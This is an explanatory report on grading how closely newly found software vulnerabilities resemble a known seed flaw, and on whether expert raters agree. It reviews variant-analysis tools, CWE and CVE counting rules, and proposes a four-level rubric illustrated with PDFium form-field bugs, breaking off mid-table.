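# Grading the distance between a known vulnerability and its variants, and measuring whether experts agree

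## Known vulnerabilities, their variants and the idea of a graded distance

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit to read data, change it or stop the program from working. Once somebody has found such a flaw, the same mistake may well exist elsewhere, because a programmer who forgot a check in one place may have forgotten it in another, and people copy code along with its flaws. Security researchers call the known flaw the seed and similar flaws variants. Authors differ on how similar a flaw must be to count as a variant. One could instead grade the similarity on an ordered scale, from nearly identical to distantly related, and then test whether experts who grade the same flaws independently agree.

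Most of what follows uses an invented example, a mail reader called Postbox. Its codebase, all the source code from which the developers build it, contains a function (a named block of instructions) called read_name. This function copies the sender's name from an incoming message into a space that holds 64 characters. The message includes a number for the name's length, and read_name copies that many characters without checking whether the number exceeds 64. If an attacker sends a name of 500 characters, the extra characters overwrite whatever Postbox kept in neighbouring memory. A skilled attacker can use this to make the program run the attacker's own instructions.

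The developers respond with a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. In Postbox, the patch is one added line that rejects any name longer than 64 characters. The US standards agency NIST describes a patch as a "repair job" and adds that this immediate solution is not necessarily the best one. The line added to Postbox repairs only read_name.

The root cause of the flaw is the missing comparison. The attacker's takeover of the program is only its effect, and people confuse the two easily. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* therefore sorts the usual phrases: "execute malicious code" describes a result, "improper bounds check" a cause. (MITRE is a US non-profit organisation. A CVE record is the public entry for one vulnerability, and the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a catalogue of over 900 types of mistake that can lead to one.)

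### Variant analysis

Once read_name is repaired, the obvious next step is to look for other places where Postbox copies text without a check. This is variant analysis, which GitHub's *About CodeQL* defines as using a known vulnerability "as a seed to find similar problems in your code". Attackers also look for variants. Google Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, reports that exploits for variants of patched vulnerabilities keep turning up in real attacks.

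Researchers used to look for variants with text search and painstaking manual reading, according to the summary of a talk at the programming conference SPLASH (2020). Query languages such as CodeQL later let them describe a faulty code pattern and have a computer list every match. Microsoft's *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL part 1* (2018) explains how the company's security team establishes a vulnerability's root cause, writes a query for code that is similar in meaning, checks the results, and stores the query so that other teams can run it on other codebases.

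Two of Microsoft's cases show how much the results of such a search can vary. One began with a faulty safety check in Chakra, the JavaScript engine of the Edge browser. Programmers often check whether an addition has overflowed by testing whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers added. This fails with small integer types, because the compiler widens the numbers before adding them and the sum never wraps around. A query for this mistake found only the original flaw in Chakra, but several more in other Windows components. The other case began with a use after free. An Edge function obtained the address of a block of memory, called code that could run an attacker's script and free the block, and then used the address. A query for that sequence found four more instances, all of which Microsoft rated critical.

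AI systems now search for variants too. The security company Trail of Bits publishes *Variant Analysis*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents. The agent starts with a search pattern that matches only the known flaw, then loosens one element at a time, reads all the matches after each change, and stops when more than half of them are false positives. Google Project Zero argues that starting from a patched bug suits language models in particular, because it gives them a concrete theory that a similar bug is probably nearby, whereas an open-ended search is full of ambiguity.

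### Why "variant" is too coarse a label

Suppose a company announces that its AI system has found twenty variants of known vulnerabilities. The announcement would be true if the system had found twenty copies of one line, which a text search would also have found. It would also be true if the system had found twenty flaws in unrelated programs that resemble the known vulnerabilities only in a general way.

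Real examples exist near both ends of the scale. *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers*, by Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues, describes a single line copied and pasted within Chromium, the codebase behind the Chrome browser, that led to a use after free. Near the other end is a flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent found in the database engine SQLite. Big Sleep's developers called it "only loosely related" to the change the agent had started from. A yes-or-no label puts both in the same category and hides a difference that the software's maintainers would want to know about. A missed copy suggests that the patch was incomplete, whereas a loose analogy is little evidence either way.

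### Four levels

The following scale was constructed for this purpose and is not a published standard. A rater assigns a level to each pair of one seed and one new vulnerability. The pairs here are invented, and the seed in each is the flaw in read_name.

1. Same function. Further down in read_name, the code copies the sender's nickname in the same unchecked way. The patch guarded the name and left the nickname alone.
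2. Same pattern in another function. Postbox also has a function called read_subject, which copies the subject line into a space of 128 characters and relies, like read_name, on the length that the message states.
3. Same root-cause class only. When a user imports a settings file, Postbox writes a colour into a list of 20 folders, at whatever position the file gives, without checking that the list has such a position. Nothing here copies text or reads a stated length. The two flaws share only the general mistake of writing outside a reserved space for want of a bounds check.
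4. Same class in a different codebase. A photo viewer from another company, which shares no code with Postbox, writes a pixel at a position that it takes from the image file, and never checks that the position lies inside the picture.

A second report of the original flaw in read_name is a duplicate, so the two reports do not count as a pair. Triage teams see more duplicates than they used to. Participants in a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public naming system for vulnerabilities, listed duplicate reports among the burdens that AI-enabled discovery has brought.

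Levels 3 and 4 rest on MITRE's observation that many vulnerabilities share the same type of weakness as their root cause, regardless of vendor or programming language. But a type can be broad or narrow. One view of the CWE catalogue starts from ten very abstract headings, such as "Incorrect Calculation", and branches down to entries as narrow as the misuse of one operator on one kind of variable. A rater who works with the ten headings will find many more related vulnerabilities than one who works with the narrow entries. The word "variant" can also cause confusion, because MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses it for the most specific kind of entry in the catalogue, which is unrelated to a variant of a seed.

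Level 4 has a worse problem, because the scale mixes similarity of code with similarity of location. If the photo viewer copied captions exactly as read_name copies names, relying on a stated length, that flaw would be closer to the seed than the folder colours are in code but further away in location. Microsoft's overflow query raises a milder form of the problem, since one unchanged pattern turned up in other Windows components but not again in Chakra. Raters will need a written rule for pairs where the two kinds of similarity conflict.

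A higher level also doesn't mean that a variant is harder to find. A common mistake in a badly tested program may take an afternoon to find. Zheng and colleagues describe a Chromium flaw for which people spent a month looking for variants and found only those in similarly built functions. Four months later, the researchers' own tool found another variant, which had the same root cause but reached it through a chain of function calls.

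### Ranking without averaging

Scales like this one are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without measuring the size of the steps between them. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example. We can rank minerals by which ones scratch which others without knowing how much harder each is than the last. Stevens accepted the median (the middle value) and percentiles for such data, but warned that averages are inaccurate to the extent that the steps are unequal.

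An invented example shows how a comparison of averages can depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. System A finds three variants, at levels 1, 1 and 4, and system B finds three, at levels 2, 2 and 3. The averages are 2 for A and about 2.3 for B, so B seems to range further from its seeds. If the move to another codebase is a far bigger step than the others, level 4 might be renumbered as 10. The order of the levels stays the same, but A now averages 4 and B still averages about 2.3, so A seems to range further. The medians are 1 for A and 2 for B under either numbering.

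Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, dispute the ban on averages. They argue that the choice of statistic should depend on the question being asked, and that methods Stevens's rules forbid have often worked well in practice. They retell a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, in which a professor is accused of selling unusually low football shirt numbers to first-year students. The numbers are only labels, but averaging them is a valid way to test the accusation. Stevens conceded that the "illegal" calculations often led to fruitful results.

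That is partly fair. Somebody who wants to average distances could say what each step is worth and why, and readers could then judge the reasons. But nobody has yet supplied such values for the four levels, and the comparison in the example above depended entirely on them. Reporting the counts at each level avoids the problem and takes one line. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, takes a similar position on choosing which flaws to deal with first. In *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, it keeps its categories in words, arguing that numbers are more useful when data are available and people agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management does not yet meet either condition.

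### Agreement and correctness

If two experts grade the same pair independently and both say level 2, they agree. They may also both be wrong.

According to Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026), analysts sometimes classify a vulnerability by its outcome instead of the condition that caused it, especially when they have little experience with root causes. Suppose two raters compare the read_name flaw with a use after free elsewhere in Postbox. Both flaws let an attacker run their own code, so both raters put the pair at level 3. They agree perfectly, but the pair does not belong on the scale, because a missing length check and a use after free are different classes of mistake. If a third rater with the same habit joined them, the rating would look more reliable but still be wrong.

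AI raters could share a bias in the same way. At the CVE Program's forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that language models may recognise the right family of weakness but choose the wrong specific type. Several models with that tendency could agree on the wrong type. Okeke also acknowledged that the reference labels in this research, which came from an existing public database, may contain errors. If those labels are themselves earlier judgements, comparing raters against them cannot fully establish whether the raters are correct.

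If a pair has one right level and two raters give it different ones, at least one of them is wrong. Low agreement is therefore enough to show that a scale, or the training of its raters, is not working, but raters can also agree and still be wrong. Nor can security experts be assumed to agree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), a study of the standard system for scoring severity, 68% of the 59 evaluators who came back for a second round gave different severity ratings to vulnerabilities they had already rated.

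Some parts of the scale have clearer right answers than others. Anyone with the source code can check whether two flaws sit in the same function. Whether they belong to the same class depends on how the classes are defined, so a rater can be right or wrong about that only after someone has defined them.

### Resemblance and route

The four levels grade only how much a variant resembles the seed, not how the finder came upon it, though people often confuse the two.

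The flaws in read_name and read_subject are a level 2 pair regardless of how the second flaw is found. One researcher might find it by reading the patch for read_name and searching for similar code. Another who has never heard of read_name might find it with a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of malformed inputs to software until something crashes. A search can also start from a known vulnerability and lead to a flaw that isn't closely related to it, as happened when the agent found the SQLite flaw. Google Project Zero says this is not uncommon among human researchers, because understanding one bug in a codebase often leads to other problems.

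The distinction affects how one should read published figures. Zheng and colleagues examined 252 reports of memory errors in Chromium. They classed a bug as a "variant" if it shared the pattern of an earlier vulnerability and someone used knowledge of that vulnerability to find it. They classed a bug as "distinct" if people first discovered it independently, even if it later proved to be related to a fixed bug. The 32 variants had survived for over three years on average, and the distinct bugs for 347 days. This gap may be due as much to how the bugs were found as to their resemblance to earlier ones, and the grouping does not allow a reader to separate the two effects. For example, a close relative of a fixed bug that a fuzzer caught within a week would count as distinct and lower that group's average.

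Grading resemblance and establishing the route also require different evidence. A rater can grade resemblance from the two pieces of code and, ideally, the patch, but establishing the route requires a record of what the finder knew and did. An AI agent's prompts and logged steps can provide that record, while a human researcher may have little more than memory.

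## How existing work defines a variant

The rules for the four levels can build on existing work. Researchers who built tools to find variants had to define what counts as one. Older classifications cover copied code, types of mistake, and whether two reports describe the same vulnerability. Most of these schemes sort flaws without ranking them, which limits their use for an ordered scale.

### The parts of a bug

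Zheng and colleagues, who studied the Chromium reports, define a variant as a bug that has the same root cause as one already fixed but remains in the codebase. Because "the same root cause" could mean many things, they divide a bug into four parts: context, assumption, violation and abuse. Their search tool, GRAPE, matches combinations of these parts against the code.

One of their examples comes from Chromium's PDF viewer, where a function called SaveData handles the user's selection in a form's list box. This function is the context. Its programmer assumed that the list box would exist the whole time SaveData ran. But one line in the function selects an option, and this can trigger an attacker's script in the document, which destroys the list box. That line is the violation, since it can make the assumption false. A later line uses the destroyed list box, which is the abuse. The patch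 added a check between the two lines, and anyone reading the patched code can infer the assumption from it.

The flaw in read_name divides the same way. The context is read_name itself, and the assumption is that every name fits in 64 characters. The violation is the line that accepts any length given in the message, and the abuse is the copy.

The researchers then used the 32 variants in their data to derive four properties, each a way a variant can resemble its seed. A function that runs another function is called the caller, and the function it runs is called the callee.

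- Code clone. Somebody copied the faulty code, so the violation and the abuse both recur.
- Similar caller. The bug sits in a sibling of the original function, such as the Windows version of a function written for Linux. The calls inside may have different names. A combo box in a PDF form, for example, has its own SaveData with the same mistake.
- Same callee. The same function or variable causes the violation, but different code may commit the abuse. In the PDF example, this covers any place that selects an option in the same way, whatever happens to the destroyed object next.
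- Same callee chain. The violation and the abuse may lie in different functions that calls connect. SaveData can finish after the list box has gone, so code that calls SaveData and then uses the list box has the same problem without selecting any option itself.

A rater could not use these labels as levels. Zheng and colleagues point out that one bug can have several properties and that the list is not exhaustive; in their data, the 32 variants have 35 labels in total. The combo box bug fits two descriptions because it sits in a sibling function and calls the same option-selecting function. Some of the overlap follows from the definitions. A search for the violation followed by the abuse finds clones, and a search for the violation alone finds those clones and more. "Similar caller" doesn't fit into that sequence, because it relaxes the context while "same callee" relaxes the abuse. A rater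 would have to decide whether the place or the misuse matters more before saying which of the two is closer to the seed.

Zheng and colleagues also interpret "the same root cause" broadly. In one pair from Skia, Chromium's graphics library, both pieces of code add up counts in a loop and multiply the total to calculate how much memory to reserve. The seed's code checks only the addition, and the new bug's code checks only the multiplication. The researchers class the new bug as a same callee chain variant, while noting that the missing checks differ. If a bug's root cause is the missing check that must be added to fix it, as it was for read_name, these two bugs have different root causes.

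The properties also don't depend on location, even though the definition refers to "the codebase". The researchers count as a clone a copy they found in Azure Data Studio, which Microsoft built from the code of the editor VS Code and then developed separately.

### The attacker's path

A definition based on particular calls is of little use when two teams have independently written similar programs, as often happens with the software used to train, run and connect AI models. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this software. It describes a vulnerability by the path an attack takes through the program, from a source, where the attacker's data enters, to a sink, the operation that does the damage.

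In their definition, a variant has a source and a sink of the same types as the seed's, and the path between them preserves what they call the trigger semantics. These include the condition that triggers the flaw, the constraints on how the data travels, the attack scenario, the missing guard, and the trust boundary that the data crosses. The implementation may differ. In their main example, function calls carry a user's file path to the dangerous operation in the seed, but in the variant the file path travels inside a command that the program runs. A tool that followed only function calls could miss the connection.

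Dong and colleagues wanted a description "narrower than a CWE class but more portable" than a signature, which is a fingerprint of code taken from one project. Such a description is attractive because it can identify variants in other projects. For example, the photo viewer that copies captions using their stated length has the same kind of source, sink and missing guard as read_name, so it counts as a variant even though it shares no code with Postbox.

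The folder-colour flaw is harder to classify. It also lets a number from outside determine where Postbox writes. The two flaws match if the source type is "a number that an attacker can choose", but not if it is "a stated length". The trust boundary is also debatable, since anybody can send a message, while a user has to choose to import a settings file. The definition requires only that the types be "semantically aligned", so two careful raters could reach different answers.

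Dong and colleagues are not quite consistent about location either. They first describe a variant as an equivalent case in another repository (a project's store of code), but later also count variants in different parts of one project. They treat two versions of a project as distinct when the relevant behaviour differs. A rater who followed that convention could treat an old release of Postbox as somebody else's program and place a flaw in it at level 4.

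Their tool, InfraScope, produces two rankings that one might mistake for a distance scale:

- Its three priority levels determine where the tool searches first. It starts with modules that do the same job as those the seed affected, moves on to modules that directly call them or that they call, and then searches everything else. A close relative of the seed could still turn up in the last group.
- Its four verdicts run from "exploitable" through "conditionally exploitable" and "library risk" to "non-exploitable". They grade whether an attacker could use a flaw. But a candidate can also receive "non-exploitable" because it does not resemble the seed, so the same verdict covers harmless code and, at least in principle, a serious flaw of another kind.

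A rating form for pairs would need separate questions about danger and resemblance. It would also need to name the seed in each pair, because Dong and colleagues sometimes attribute one new flaw to several references, and its distance from each may differ.

### A broken rule

*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "recurring pattern bugs" instead of "variants". These are similar errors that come from misusing the same piece of code, the same code pattern or the same API (one or more functions that one part of a program offers to others). The paper's tool, BugStone, uses a language model to read a patch and write a short rule for correct use, then checks other places in the code against that rule.

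Wu and colleagues give a worked example from Linux. A macro, which programmers use much like a function, creates a queue for background work. When memory runs short, it can fail and return an empty value, which causes an error if used. The rule is that the caller must check the value before using it. Different programmers can make this mistake in different drivers and years, and Wu and colleagues found fixes for it dating from 2016 to 2023.

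A written rule gives raters something definite to check, but a flaw that breaks the rule is not automatically a variant. BugStone examined 197 uses of the queue macro and flagged ten. The researchers confirmed that four violated the rule and judged three to be bugs similar to the seed. To exclude the fourth, they must have applied some standard of similarity beyond the rule.

The wording of the rule matters just as much. For read_name, the rule might be "Compare a stated length with the reserved space before copying." The flaws in read_subject and the caption code break this rule, but the flaw in the folder colours does not. A broader rule, "Check every number from outside before using it as a length or a position", covers all three. Wu and colleagues want rules that capture a pattern instead of one function's name. This is sensible for finding bugs, but it lets whoever writes the rule decide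 how broad the pattern is. A rater who writes the rule after seeing the new flaw can make it broad enough to cover almost any pair.

Sharing an API is also weaker evidence when the API is widely available. One of their examples is strncpy, a text-copying function available to practically every C program. If Linux and an unrelated mail reader both misuse it, they may have nothing else in common.

### Copied and similar code

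People who study duplicated code usually sort it into four clone types. In type 1, the copies are identical apart from spacing, layout and comments. Type 2 also allows different names, fixed values and data types. Type 3 also allows added, removed or changed statements. Type 4 covers code that does the same job but is written differently.

If read_subject matched read_name line for line except for the name and 128 in place of 64, it would be a type 2 clone. The folder colour code would not be a clone of any type, because it does a different job.

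Clone types look promising for an ordered scale because types 1 to 3 allow progressively more editing. Where type 3 ends is vague, since people set different limits on how much a copy can change and still count as a copy. Type 4 does not simply continue the scale, because it concerns what code does, while types 1 to 3 concern how it is written. A heavily edited copy can behave differently from its original, and functions written independently can do the same thing.

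A more basic objection is that clone types don't show whether code contains the flaw. The patched version of read_name differs from the vulnerable version by one added line, so it is a type 3 clone and probably resembles the vulnerable version more than anything else in Postbox does, yet it no longer has the flaw. Zheng and colleagues criticise similarity-based bug detectors because these tools can report patched code as vulnerable when the patch changes little of the surrounding code. Clone types could help a rater describe how alike two pieces of code are, but only after somebody has established that both contain the flaw.

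### Types of mistake

MITRE's CWE catalogue has ten abstract headings at the top, called pillars. Below them are classes, bases and variants, each more specific than the last. A class, such as "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption", is typically independent of language and technology. A base has enough detail to suggest how to detect or prevent the mistake. A variant is usually tied to a particular product type, language or technology. One example is an incomplete validation method in Struts, a toolkit for building websites in Java.

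MITRE also describes the levels by counting dimensions, such as behaviour, resource and language. A class typically has one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. An entry with two dimensions could therefore be a class or a base, and one with three could be a base or a variant.

These levels rank headings by how specific they are, but a rater needs to know how far apart two flaws are. Counting the steps from each flaw up to the nearest heading they share would not measure this consistently, because the steps are not comparable across the catalogue. Risk Based Prioritization, an online guide to ranking vulnerabilities, gives a maximum depth of six levels for the catalogue but only four for the branch under "Incorrect Calculation".

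The word "class" can also mislead raters. Use after free is a root-cause class under level 3, but the CWE catalogue lists it as a variant. A rater who took "same class" to mean "same CWE class" would use a broader category and accept pairs that belong outside level 3.

Some vulnerabilities involve more than one entry. Suppose Postbox reserves space for an attachment's title by adding one to the stated length, and an attacker chooses a length so large that the sum wraps around to zero. The copy then overruns the reserved space. MITRE calls this a chain, in which the faulty addition is the primary weakness, or root cause, and the overrun is the resultant weakness. The title flaw shares only the resultant weakness with read_name. For level 3, a rater should compare primary weaknesses, because comparing resultant ones would go back to grouping flaws by their effects.

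### One vulnerability or two

Grading a pair requires two separate vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set out how the organisations that the program authorises to assign CVE identifiers should count vulnerabilities. The main test is whether two flaws are independently fixable, which NIST explains as whether people can fix one bug separately from others. The unchecked nickname in read_name would pass this test because the developers could fix it with its own line of code.

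The CVE Program counts conditions that depend on each other as one vulnerability. Its example is a buffer overflow that happens only when an integer overflow does. Under this rule, the attachment title flaw would get one identifier despite its two CWE entries.

Different attack routes can lead to the same vulnerability. CERT/CC observes that a report often describes one way to exploit a flaw when an attacker could reach the same code by another. This is a gap in the path-based definition of a variant, because two paths to one faulty line might look like a seed and its variant even though a single repair would remove both.

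When a flaw appears in several products, the decision to assign separate identifiers depends on code lineage, meaning whether the products' code descends from a common original. Suppose another company builds a mail reader from a copy of Postbox and inherits the flaw in read_name. The two products share the vulnerable code, so the CVE Program forbids a second identifier. On the four-level scale, the code would be as close as possible, but the codebases would be different. The photo viewer shares no code with Postbox, so its flaw should get its own identifier.

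The CVE Program's default is to assign one identifier when an organisation can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, and different identifiers when it can't tell whether two products share vulnerable code. The number of CVE records therefore depends partly on what the assigning organisations couldn't find out.

Those who assign CVE identifiers have even more freedom when a patch is incomplete. They may treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability or keep the existing identifier. This rule could apply to the nickname flaw, which the patch for read_name left in place. So CVE identifiers may be least helpful in deciding whether there is a pair to grade at level 1, where seed and variant are closest.

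The counting method has also changed. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), an archived draft, proposed separating vulnerabilities by bug type and version and merging them when both matched. Under that approach, read_name and read_subject would probably have shared an entry. The CVE Program (2016) then proposed replacing vulnerability type with independent fixability. Seeds collected from old and new CVE records may therefore mix different units.

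The current rules still leave each assigning organisation to judge what "independently fixable" means. *The CVE program's new rules*, Semgrep's commentary on an earlier edition, found much ambiguity in how to treat flaws in software dependencies, protocols and frameworks. AI companies will face the same difficulty, because the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires participating companies to check for duplicate or overlapping findings but offers no separate test for recognising them.

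### How the schemes map to the four levels

The mapping below is this report's own and does not appear in any of the schemes. "No mapping" means the scheme gives a rater no basis for choosing that level. CWE and the clone types are at least partly ordered, but neither ranks pairs on a scale from the same function to a different codebase.

| Scheme | Ordered? | 1. Same function | 2. Same pattern, another function | 3. Same class only | 4. Same class, different codebase |
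|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE's properties | No, and they overlap | No separate category | Any of the four properties may apply | No mapping | Copied code can qualify, but a shared class alone cannot |
| InfraScope's definition | No | Possible, but two paths may lead to one flaw | Variant if the trigger semantics match | Depends on how broad the source and sink types are | Variant if the trigger semantics match; a shared class is not enough |
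| BugStone's rules | No | Both flaws break the same rule | Both flaws break the same rule | Only if the rule is broad | Only if both programs use the same API or code pattern |
| Clone types | Types 1 to 3 are; type 4 is a different kind of similarity | Possible if code recurs within the function | Usually types 1 to 3 | No mapping | Clones can cross codebases, but a shared class does not make a clone |
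| CWE levels | Yes, by how specific the heading is | No mapping, because CWE ignores location | No mapping, although a narrow entry may come close | Same primary weakness, at a level agreed beforehand | Same test as for level 3, because CWE ignores location |
| CVE counting rules | No | One vulnerability or two, especially after an incomplete patch | Two if independently fixable | Two if independently fixable | Usually two, but one if the products share the vulnerable code |

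## A written rubric for grading a pair

No existing scheme gives raters enough guidance to choose between the four levels, so the rubric below is original to this report. No group of raters has tried it. The people running a study first decide what the raters will see, and the raters then answer a short series of yes-or-no questions.

The running example is the list box bug in Chromium's PDF viewer, with invented companions. The bug is in CFFL_ListBox::SaveData, a function in PDFium (2014), the open-source library that displays PDF files in Chromium. SaveData works with the list box on the screen and the widget, which represents the form field in the document. If the user may select several entries, SaveData goes through them one at a time, reading each from the list box and calling SetOptionSelection to record the selected ones in the widget. That call can let a script destroy the list box,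 which SaveData then reads again for the next entry.

### What the raters need

Raters need the seed's patch, because public descriptions can be too vague to tell one flaw from another. MITRE's *CVE-2023-2932* (2023) describes the list box bug as a "use after free in PDF" that an attacker could exploit with a crafted file. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-2931* (2023) has an identical description for a different flaw, in the code for combo boxes (drop-down lists). To tell the two apart, a rater has to trace each record to its patch. Tenable's *CVE-2023-2932* (2023) links the list box record to Chromium bug 1444581. Chromium (2023) lists that bug number in an import of six changes from PDFium, and one of them, "Observe widget across SetOptionSelection() calls", is almost certainly the patch.

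A simplified version of the patch can also mislead a rater. The illustration by Zheng and colleagues has one added check, after SetOptionSelection. A later copy of the file in PDFium has three checks that the older copy lacks, one after each of the two calls to SetOptionSelection and one after ClearSelection, which wipes the old selection. Suppose somebody reports that a script can destroy the list box during ClearSelection. The report is a duplicate if the patch covered that call, and a new flaw at level 1 if it didn't. A rater can't tell which from the later copy, because its checks may come from several repairs.

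The study should also specify the revision of the code, meaning the exact saved version, for each flaw. For the seed, this is the last revision before the patch. For the new flaw, it is the revision in which the finder reported it. Developers rename and split functions over time, so a rater who reads only the newest code could wrongly conclude that two flaws were never in the same function.

### The root-cause sentence

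Somebody who has not seen the new flaw then writes the seed's root cause in one sentence. For the list box bug, the sentence could be "The function keeps using a form object after a call that can run a document's script and destroy that object, without checking that the object still exists."

As with BugStone's rules, the wording matters because it can change the level. In the list box example, the script destroys the list box, but in the similar bug that GRAPE found in the combo box's SaveData, the script destroys the widget. The sentence above covers both. If it named the list box instead of "a form object", it would exclude the combo box bug and move that pair from level 2 to level 3. A sentence as broad as "The program uses an object after destroying it" would cover every use after free, so no pair could be at level 3.

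The writer should therefore describe the kind of call, the kind of object and the missing check, but leave out names from the code. The sentence must be true of the seed's code before the patch, false of it afterwards, and false of at least one other flaw in the same class.

Some pairs will still be difficult to grade. Chromium's entry for the other combo box flaw, CVE-2023-2931, shows that PDFium ignored the result of the function SetPopup. The developer who fixed it explained that "Operation must not continue when false is returned." If SetPopup returns false because a script has destroyed the combo box, the sentence fits this flaw and the pair is at level 2, but if false means some other kind of failure, the pair is at level 3. A rater would have to read SetPopup to find out.

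### Which earlier bug is the seed?

The seed can be either the bug the finder declared as the starting point or the closest earlier bug anyone can locate. Dong and colleagues use a declared seed, which they call the "reference vulnerability".

The choice of seed can change the level, as it does for GRAPE's combo box bug if an older repair reached the same function. The declared seed is the list box bug. The new flaw has the same pattern but is in another function, so the pair is at level 2. But PDFium has an older bug involving ResetFieldAppearance, which redraws a form field and can also run a script that destroys the widget. Zheng and colleagues report that the developers responded by patching every place that called ResetFieldAppearance. In PDFium's source, the combo box's SaveData calls this function. If the older repair reached SaveData, developers had already fixed a bug with this pattern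 where GRAPE found the new one, so the new flaw is at level 1 when measured from the older bug.

This is an inference from the source code, and the patch for the older bug could disprove it. The older copy of the list box's SaveData is consistent with it, since that copy already has a check after ResetFieldAppearance but none after SetOptionSelection.

Choosing the closest earlier bug gives the lowest level that any earlier bug would give. The level therefore depends on how long someone is willing to search, since further searching can lower it but never raise it. A project like Chromium, with a long public history of bugs, will tend to produce lower levels than a project that keeps few records, even if the finders are equally inventive.

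A declared seed avoids these problems, but the finder chooses which seed to declare. A company that wants its AI system to look inventive could declare a distant seed and omit a closer one the system had also read.

I would not expect one choice to suit every study, because the two seeds measure different things.

Comparing a new flaw with its declared seed shows how far the finder moved, while comparing it with the closest earlier bug shows how much of the flaw was already known. Raters grade the flaw against the declared seed. The form also has room for a closer earlier bug, which the rater looks for within a fixed time, such as an hour in the project's bug tracker. If the finder declared several seeds, each forms its own pair with the new flaw. If the finder declared none, as with most bugs that fuzzers catch, the rater can use only the closest earlier bug.

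### The tests

Every pair starts as unrelated. The rater answers the four questions in the table from top to bottom, and each yes moves the pair to the level in that row until the first no settles the level. The rater still answers the remaining questions, because those answers will show whether the scale works.

| Level reached by a yes | Test | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Do the flaws belong to the same root-cause class? | Flaws whose primary weakness falls under a CWE entry agreed beforehand, here "Use After Free" | Flaws that share only an effect, such as letting an attacker run code |
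| 3 | Are the flaws in the same codebase? | Different folders and versions of one repository | Copies that another team maintains, even if they are identical |
| 2 | Does the root-cause sentence fit the new flaw as written? | Different names, different form objects and different later uses of the object | Flaws that the sentence fits only after rewording |
| 1 | Does the missing check belong in the same function? | Another line of the function, or a renamed or copied version of it | Different functions that happen to share a name |

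The second test needs a narrower definition of a codebase than "all the source code from which developers build a program". PDFium has its own repository, and Chromium imports its changes automatically. The Qt Project, which makes a toolkit for building applications, also has a copy of the combo box function. Under the broad definition, PDFium would belong to the codebase of every program that includes it. In the rubric, a codebase is therefore the repository where the maintainers make the repair. The drawback is that a flaw in PDFium and one in Chromium's own window code count as being in different codebases, although both reach users in the same browser.

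The last test depends on where the missing check belongs, because a use after free can involve several functions. For example, the code that called SaveData may go on to use the destroyed list box. If the check belongs in that calling function, the flaw is in that function. Raters should also be careful with names, since the list box and the combo box each have a function called SaveData. Matching functions by name alone caused four of GRAPE's 23 false alarms.

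These invented companions show one pair at each level, with the list box bug as the seed:

1. Same function. The patch guards SetOptionSelection but leaves ClearSelection unguarded, and ClearSelection can also run a script that destroys the list box. The root-cause sentence fits, and the missing check belongs in the same SaveData.
2. Same pattern in another function. PDFium gains a colour picker for forms. Its own SaveData records the chosen colour, which can run a script that destroys the picker, and then uses the picker again. GRAPE's real combo box bug is also at this level.
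3. Same root-cause class only. PDFium frees a bookmark's title when the user closes the bookmark panel, but keeps the title's address and reads from it when the panel reopens. No script is involved, so the sentence does not fit.
4. Same class in a different codebase. A photo viewer from another company frees a picture when the user closes it, and a timer then tries to draw the picture's thumbnail.

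### Pairs without a level

Three further answers cover reports that don't belong on the scale.

A report is a duplicate if applying the seed's patch to the reported code removes the flaw. A new script that destroys the list box through the same call to SetOptionSelection is a duplicate. So is an unpatched copy of SaveData in another product, in line with the CVE Program's rule on shared code. A flaw that remains after the patch is not a duplicate, even if it is only one line away.

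A pair is unrelated if the rater knows both root causes and they belong to different classes. For example, one flaw might make PDFium's font code write past the end of a list. A second flaw with the same effect or in the same function is still unrelated if its root cause belongs to a different class. A pair can't be graded as unrelated if the rater doesn't know one of the causes.

If the evidence needed for a test is missing, the rater answers that the pair cannot be rated and must name what is missing. A rater who has all the evidence must choose a level, even if the pair is difficult, and can note any doubt beside it.

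A recent flaw in Foxit PDF Editor shows why the last answer is necessary. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56355 · Foxitsoftware · Foxit Pdf Editor+1* (2026), the editor crashes when a script operates on a list box, resets the form and repeats the operation, because it doesn't adequately check that the form objects are still valid. That sounds very much like the seed, and PDFium's list box file credits Foxit with the original code. The flaw could be the seed itself, still present in Foxit's copy, or a new mistake in code that Foxit wrote later. Its class is also uncertain, because the entry calls it a use after free but also mentions improperly initialised fields. Another Foxit flaw, in Lutra Security's *Foxit PDF Editor/Reader Form Field Use-After-Free Vulnerability* (2026), also involves a script that resets form fields and damages an object. Without Foxit's source code, a rater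 can only guess how close either flaw is to the list box bug.

### Testing whether the levels form a single ladder

The rubric assumes that a pair that passes a later test has also passed the earlier ones. In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described scales with this property, now called cumulative or Guttman scales. Suppose you ask people whether they can swim one length of a pool, ten lengths and fifty lengths. Anybody who can swim fifty can also swim ten and one, so you can work out from the number of yes answers which answers were yes.

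A reader can check the four levels by asking whether two flaws share a function, a pattern, a class and a codebase, in that order, and writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. A copy of the function in another codebase counts as the same function. The four answers have 16 possible combinations. If each pattern belongs to one class, two flaws with the same pattern must also share a class, which rules out four combinations and leaves 12.

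Only five of the 12 fit the ladder. They are 1111 for level 1, 0111 for level 2, 0011 for level 3, 0010 for level 4 and 0000 for an unrelated pair. The other seven have a yes after the first no in the rubric's order of questions:

| Code | What the pair shares | Invented example, with the list box bug as seed | Rubric's result |
|---|---|---|---|
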